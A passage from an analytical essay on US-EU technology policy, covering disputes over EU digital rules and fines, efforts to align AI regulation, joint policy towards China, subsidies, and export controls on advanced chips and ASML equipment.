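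The dispute grew in July 2026. Two days before the Google fine, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that members of Congress wanted both laws investigated under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets a president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the government finds unreasonable or discriminatory. After the fine, the US government said that the trade deal was in jeopardy and complained of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). Trump announced the investigation the next day. Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* that he promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American companies would be "entirely reversed".

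The United States complains that the EU has written its rules so that they fall mostly on American companies, and then collects large fines from them. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2 percent of the EU budget, a larger share than many member states pay in. The EU replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate business in its territory, and that its laws apply to companies because of their size and conduct, regardless of nationality.

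The EU has the stronger argument about Google's conduct. In the US Justice Department's case over the company's search monopoly, an American judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. The Google fine was also far below the DMA's maximum of 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the DMA falls mainly on American companies, because they dominate the markets it covers, and members of Congress can object to that even if the EU had no bad intent. Brattberg warned in 2021 about how the law would look in Washington, and this has mattered more than what the EU intended.

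Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist quoted by 冯, noted that Section 301 lets Washington retaliate in a different field from the one in dispute, so a fine on a search engine could lead to tariffs on European goods that have nothing to do with technology.

### Aligning AI legislation

Brattberg's advice on AI became more ambitious in spring 2021. In December 2020 he had asked for common principles and a working group. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and two weeks later Brattberg wrote that "aligning EU and U.S. legislation" on AI should be a top priority for the future Council. He did not explain what this would involve.

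To align their AI rules, the US and EU would first have had to agree on what counts as an AI system and which uses are risky enough to need special rules. Congress would then have had to pass a law with duties similar to the EU's on training data, record-keeping and human oversight, or at least give federal agencies the power to impose them. Each side would also have had to accept safety assessments made on the other's territory so that companies didn't have to test everything twice. Brattberg acknowledged in 2024 that officials in the Trade and Technology Council had made little headway even on accepting each other's assessments of green technology products.

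Timing also made agreement difficult. The EU already had a draft law, and Congress had nothing comparable close to passage, so "aligning" the two would mostly have meant persuading Americans to adopt something like the European text or Europeans to weaken it. By October 2024, Brattberg's advice was more modest. In his essay in Fried and colleagues, he counted AI regulation among the areas where the Council had been useful, but recommended only a common approach to managing AI risks. In the same collection, Frances Burwell argued that talks on how to implement the AI Act would determine how compatible American and European rules were in practice. Such talks were a more realistic aim, since regulators can settle many details without new legislation.

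The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

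US federal policy moved in the other direction. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI safety and then told agencies to remove obstacles to AI development. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU was giving companies more time to meet its binding requirements, but a company that sells hiring software in both markets still has to prepare for them, though less urgently.

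Europe had strong reasons of its own for the proposed delay. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and European businesses had lobbied for more time. American pressure may also have helped, as Trump had been attacking European technology rules all year. In his October 2024 essay, before Trump's re-election, Brattberg already expected the EU to spend the next five years debating competitiveness and a "more business-friendly approach to regulations".

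The pledge on network usage fees looks more like a true concession, because the EU made it as part of a deal to limit American tariffs. But the EU gave up fairly little, since many of its governments already opposed the fees.

The two sides have also converged somewhat, with one moving towards the other for its own reasons. In late 2023, the United States withdrew its proposal to guarantee free data flows in a trade agreement under negotiation at the World Trade Organization. The text negotiators announced in July 2024 lets governments restrict data flows to protect privacy, as the EU had wanted. Propp saw "a degree of convergence" in this, although the United States did not join the agreement because it wanted more freedom to restrict data on national security grounds.

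The closest American match to the EU's AI rules is a law California passed in September 2025, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published that July, includes similar measures, so a developer can use much of the same safety work for both. California acted without any agreement between Washington and Brussels, and Trump's December order was meant to discourage state laws of this kind.

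## Joint technology policy towards China

In January 2019, trade talks between the United States and the EU were going badly. Washington wanted a broad deal that included agriculture and government contracts, while the EU wanted to cover only industrial tariffs and some regulatory differences. Donald Trump was also threatening tariffs on European cars. In *EU-U.S. Trade Talks Should Be About China*, Brattberg (2019) advised the two sides to finish a small deal quickly, set aside the car tariffs and turn to China, on which they already agreed.

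The United States and the EU both complained that China stole intellectual property, subsidised its companies heavily and pressed foreign firms to hand over their technology. American, European and Japanese trade officials were already discussing reforms to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Brattberg thought that a common position among the three would help push China to change. He recognised that this would be difficult under Trump, who had called the EU a "foe" and suggested that it was a worse trade offender than China.

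### The case for acting together

By December 2020, Brattberg had extended this argument from trade to technology. He started from the premise that China's use of technology threatens liberal democracy, privacy and fair competition. The Chinese government uses digital tools to watch its own citizens, and Chinese companies sell such tools abroad. He also saw Beijing using loans and aid to win developing countries' votes at the United Nations.

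His other premise was that neither the United States nor Europe could set world standards or secure its supply chains alone. Computer chips are probably the best evidence for this. American companies design many of the most advanced chips and supply the design software, but the best machines for printing circuits onto chips come from ASML, a Dutch company with a long lead over its competitors.

Brattberg concluded that the United States and the EU should act together and bring in partners such as Japan. But cooperation also depends on how they choose to deal with each other. When the United States needs another country's help, it is strong enough to either negotiate for it or use pressure to get it.

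Many of the measures Brattberg proposed would close gaps between American and European controls. If the United States restricts a chipmaking tool and European governments do not, a Chinese company can buy a European version. He therefore wanted common definitions of critical technologies and matching export controls, especially on semiconductors. Investment screening closes another route, since a company that cannot buy a restricted product may try to buy its maker. He also proposed jointly auditing and diversifying supply chains, and closer monitoring of scientific partnerships.

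Brattberg's proposed limits on surveillance exports could keep Western companies from assisting repression in China, but they would do little to curb China's own exports, since it makes plenty of surveillance technology itself. To address those exports, he relied on global standards for surveillance and on a "liberal democratic alternative" to the Chinese model, which the United States and the EU would develop with partners such as Japan.

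Brattberg wanted both Europe and developing countries to have affordable alternatives to Chinese 5G equipment. The leading suppliers of this equipment were European and Chinese, as Ulrike Franke noted in *Artificial divide*, a paper written for the European Council on Foreign Relations around the time Biden took office. 5G was a comfortable subject for Europeans because replacing Huawei could bring European companies business, whereas controls on chipmaking tools would cost ASML sales.

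Brattberg also suggested that Washington consult Europe about a wider group of democracies, either a "D-10" or a "T-12". Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had proposed the D-10 in May 2020, mainly to develop alternative suppliers of 5G equipment. The group would have added Australia, India and South Korea to the G7. Two American writers, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, proposed the T-12, a group of twelve "techno-democracies". Their list dropped Italy from the D-10 and added Finland, Sweden and Israel.

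Neither list of members included the EU, which is awkward for a programme based on US–EU cooperation. Franke advised including the EU in such forums wherever possible to avoid dividing its member states. Neither group was formed.

### Europe's reluctance to take sides

Many European governments did not want to choose between the United States and China. On 30 December 2020, a week after Brattberg's paper appeared, the EU concluded negotiations with Beijing on a Comprehensive Agreement on Investment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's incoming national security adviser, had asked the EU to consult Washington first, but Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron strongly backed the deal. It would have opened more of the Chinese market to European investors and limited forced technology transfers. Brattberg wanted the EU to pursue some of these aims jointly with the United States.

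The agreement stalled within months. On 22 March 2021, the United States, the EU, Britain and Canada imposed coordinated sanctions on China over human rights violations in Xinjiang. China retaliated with sanctions on members of the European Parliament, among others. In May, Brattberg called this "a watershed moment" and thought that alignment on China was "falling into place". Two weeks later the Parliament froze its work on ratifying the agreement.

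Brattberg gave Biden's officials some of the credit, because they had promised not to force allies into an "us-or-them" choice. That probably helped, but China's retaliation seems to have mattered more, since it targeted the legislators whose consent the agreement needed. Brattberg also reported that most European governments still favoured engagement with Beijing and feared being used by the United States in its competition with China. He had little sympathy for this caution, and told the EU to drop the idea that hedging was prudent.

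The two sides also wanted to cooperate on AI for different reasons. Franke found that Europeans mainly wanted AI to respect democratic values, while Americans mainly wanted to keep China from gaining an advantage. Of 21 national AI strategies that EU members had published or drafted, very few discussed the balance of power between states. France's did, but it warned against becoming a "digital colony" of American companies as well as Chinese ones.

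These aims call for different policies. Governments need common rules they can enforce at home to promote ethical AI, but export controls and investment screening to slow China. Franke also pointed out that if the United States adopted the same standards, European companies would lose the commercial advantage the EU hoped to gain from trustworthy AI. She thought the two sides should start with less controversial work, such as military logistics and maintenance within NATO.

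By October 2024, Brattberg was describing a similar gap in policy towards China as a whole. Washington saw China mainly as a security problem and was more willing to bypass WTO rules, while Europe still saw it mainly as a trade problem, although Beijing's support for Russia's war had begun to change this. That year's tariffs on Chinese electric cars are an example. Biden raised the American tariff to 100 percent. The EU investigated how much each manufacturer had received in subsidies, then set extra duties of up to 35.3 percent. Both were acting against Chinese overcapacity, but the American tariff was high enough to shut out most Chinese cars, while the European duties still let many in.

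The EU has since moved closer to the American view of China, at least in its official language. By September 2026, that language was in line with NATO's harder position, according to chinaobservers' *The Evolution of the EU and NATO Discourse on China* (2026).

### Subsidies and industrial policy

After the Inflation Reduction Act, Brattberg also considered how the United States and the EU could subsidise their own industries without harming each other. For *Designing a US-EU industrial and trade policy*, Meyers, Brattberg and colleagues (2023) interviewed current and former officials on both sides and concluded that China was a far greater industrial threat to the United States and Europe than they were to each other.

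Their brief offers a useful test: subsidies can coexist if both sides have a small share of world production and neither is likely to dominate soon, because each can then build up its industry without taking much from the other. Chip manufacturing passed this test. Both sides had a declining share of production and worried about future supplies, and they coordinated their subsidies closely. The European Commission was more comfortable with the American chip subsidies than with the tax credits for electric cars, which threatened an industry Europe wanted to lead.

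The seven authors also proposed a "club" for coordinating subsidies and trade measures within WTO rules. Their model was a French subsidy for electric cars that would take account of the emissions from making and shipping each vehicle. Because Chinese factories rely heavily on coal, the subsidy would exclude most cars made in China without naming the country. This suited the EU, which didn't want to single China out. But the approach only works where governments can find a neutral criterion that excludes Chinese products, and it is hard to think of one for advanced chips or AI models.

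The brief advised Americans to "recognize the limits of Europe's hawkishness on China". The Commission wanted to reduce dependence on China, but Olaf Scholz, then German chancellor, thought that was a job for companies, and Macron valued France's commercial ties with Beijing. The advice was more patient than Brattberg's had been in 2021.

In October 2024, Brattberg recommended coordinating tariffs on Chinese goods beyond electric cars and preparing for Chinese economic coercion. He also warned against a "subsidy race" and suggested AI and green energy as sectors where American and European industrial policies need not compete. Neither sector fits the 2023 test well. Green energy had caused the dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, and American companies already lead in AI. Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4 percent in *Transatlantic cooperation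 on AI and national security* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE.

His view still has some merit. Calcara and Meyers expected the large AI data centres that the Commission is supporting to rely heavily on American-designed chips. If so, European subsidies would bring business to American companies, at least for now, but would do less for digital sovereignty.

### Controls on advanced chips

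In 2020, Brattberg singled out semiconductors as the technology most in need of aligned export controls. US and European governments have since adopted many controls on chips, but decided few of them jointly.

| Date | Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Broad US controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Washington alone |
| 2023 | Dutch limits on some older ASML machines | The Dutch government, under US pressure |
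| By October 2023 | Coordination of chip subsidies | Washington and the EU together |
| January 2025 | Worldwide US rules on AI chips, dropped in May | Washington alone |
| 2025 | US bans on certain chips for China, later relaxed | Washington, partly in bargaining with Beijing |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica, a group to protect the AI supply chain from Chinese control | Washington, with individual countries |
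| November 2026 | US licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Washington alone |

Dutch cooperation mattered because ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines used to print circuits on advanced chips. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and it has never shipped any of them to China. But skilled manufacturers can still make fairly advanced chips with its older deep ultraviolet machines, as the Chinese company SMIC did in 2023 for a Huawei phone. The United States therefore wanted the Netherlands to restrict older machines too.

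The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets the United States control goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software. Calcara and Meyers wrote that the Biden administration had reportedly proposed using the rule against the Netherlands unless it tightened its own restrictions. Brattberg had praised Biden's officials in 2021 for not bullying Europe over China, but they were prepared to threaten an ally over chips.

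Some European policymakers suspected that the controls also served to help American toolmakers. The Netherlands strictly limited ASML while some American competitors regularly received export licences. American officials could reply that ASML had been earning a growing share of its revenue in China. It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked, because they slowed Chinese chipmakers but also gave them a strong reason to develop their own equipment.

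The EU's division of powers was another obstacle to aligning American and European export controls, as Brattberg had asked. Security is mainly a matter for national governments, and some of them have declared that "the Commission has no role to play" in it. American officials who wanted to stop a shipment of ASML machines therefore had to deal with the Dutch government. ECFR's *The power of control* urged the EU to upgrade its export-control policy and set its own red lines on technology for China. In December 2025 the Commission published a new economic security strategy with proposals for better coordination, but a common system would require national governments to give up some of their power over export controls.

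Under Trump, chip controls also became part of the bargaining with China. In April 2025 his administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it allowed them again, reportedly in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In September it extended its controls to companies majority-owned by firms already on its restricted list. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, which hurt European manufacturers as well as American ones. In October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and European governments had no part in the settlement. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with roughly six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25 percent fee.

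### New American rules in 2026

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by an American law firm, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips, in one building or across linked sites. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home.

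The rule applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in Europe. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of Biden's January 2025 AI chip rules, which had placed Poland and the Baltic states in a stricter tier despite their strong support for American security policy. The new rule adds licence requirements for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries but does not sort EU members into tiers.

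The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, could cause a worse quarrel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the bill would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

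In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that another of the measures would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

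Brattberg partly anticipated this in October 2024, when he warned that Trump might make wider use of sanctions that reach foreign companies and that the EU might retaliate under its anti-coercion law. He presented this as a risk of Trump's return, but the MATCH Act has support from both parties and resembles what Biden's officials had threatened to do to the Netherlands.

Calcara and Meyers identified three obstacles to cooperation in April 2026: unpredictable American policy, disagreement among EU countries about China, and Washington's habit of discounting its allies' interests. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in the same month that Trump offered China the H200, illustrates all three. By April, Sweden and Greece had joined, but the Netherlands was hesitant to join an American-led group that bypassed the EU.

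Calcara and Meyers thought Europe could gain more influence by acting together, since chipmakers everywhere need ASML's machines. That is plausible, but threatening to withhold the machines would be risky because Europe also needs American chips. For the near term, they recommended regular talks and joint planning for Chinese retaliation. They suggested starting with legacy chips, which are older and simpler, because China could flood the world market with them and drive out other producers. Meyers and Brattberg gave similar advice in 2023, when they recommended that the US and EU begin with industries in which China threatened them more than they threatened each other.
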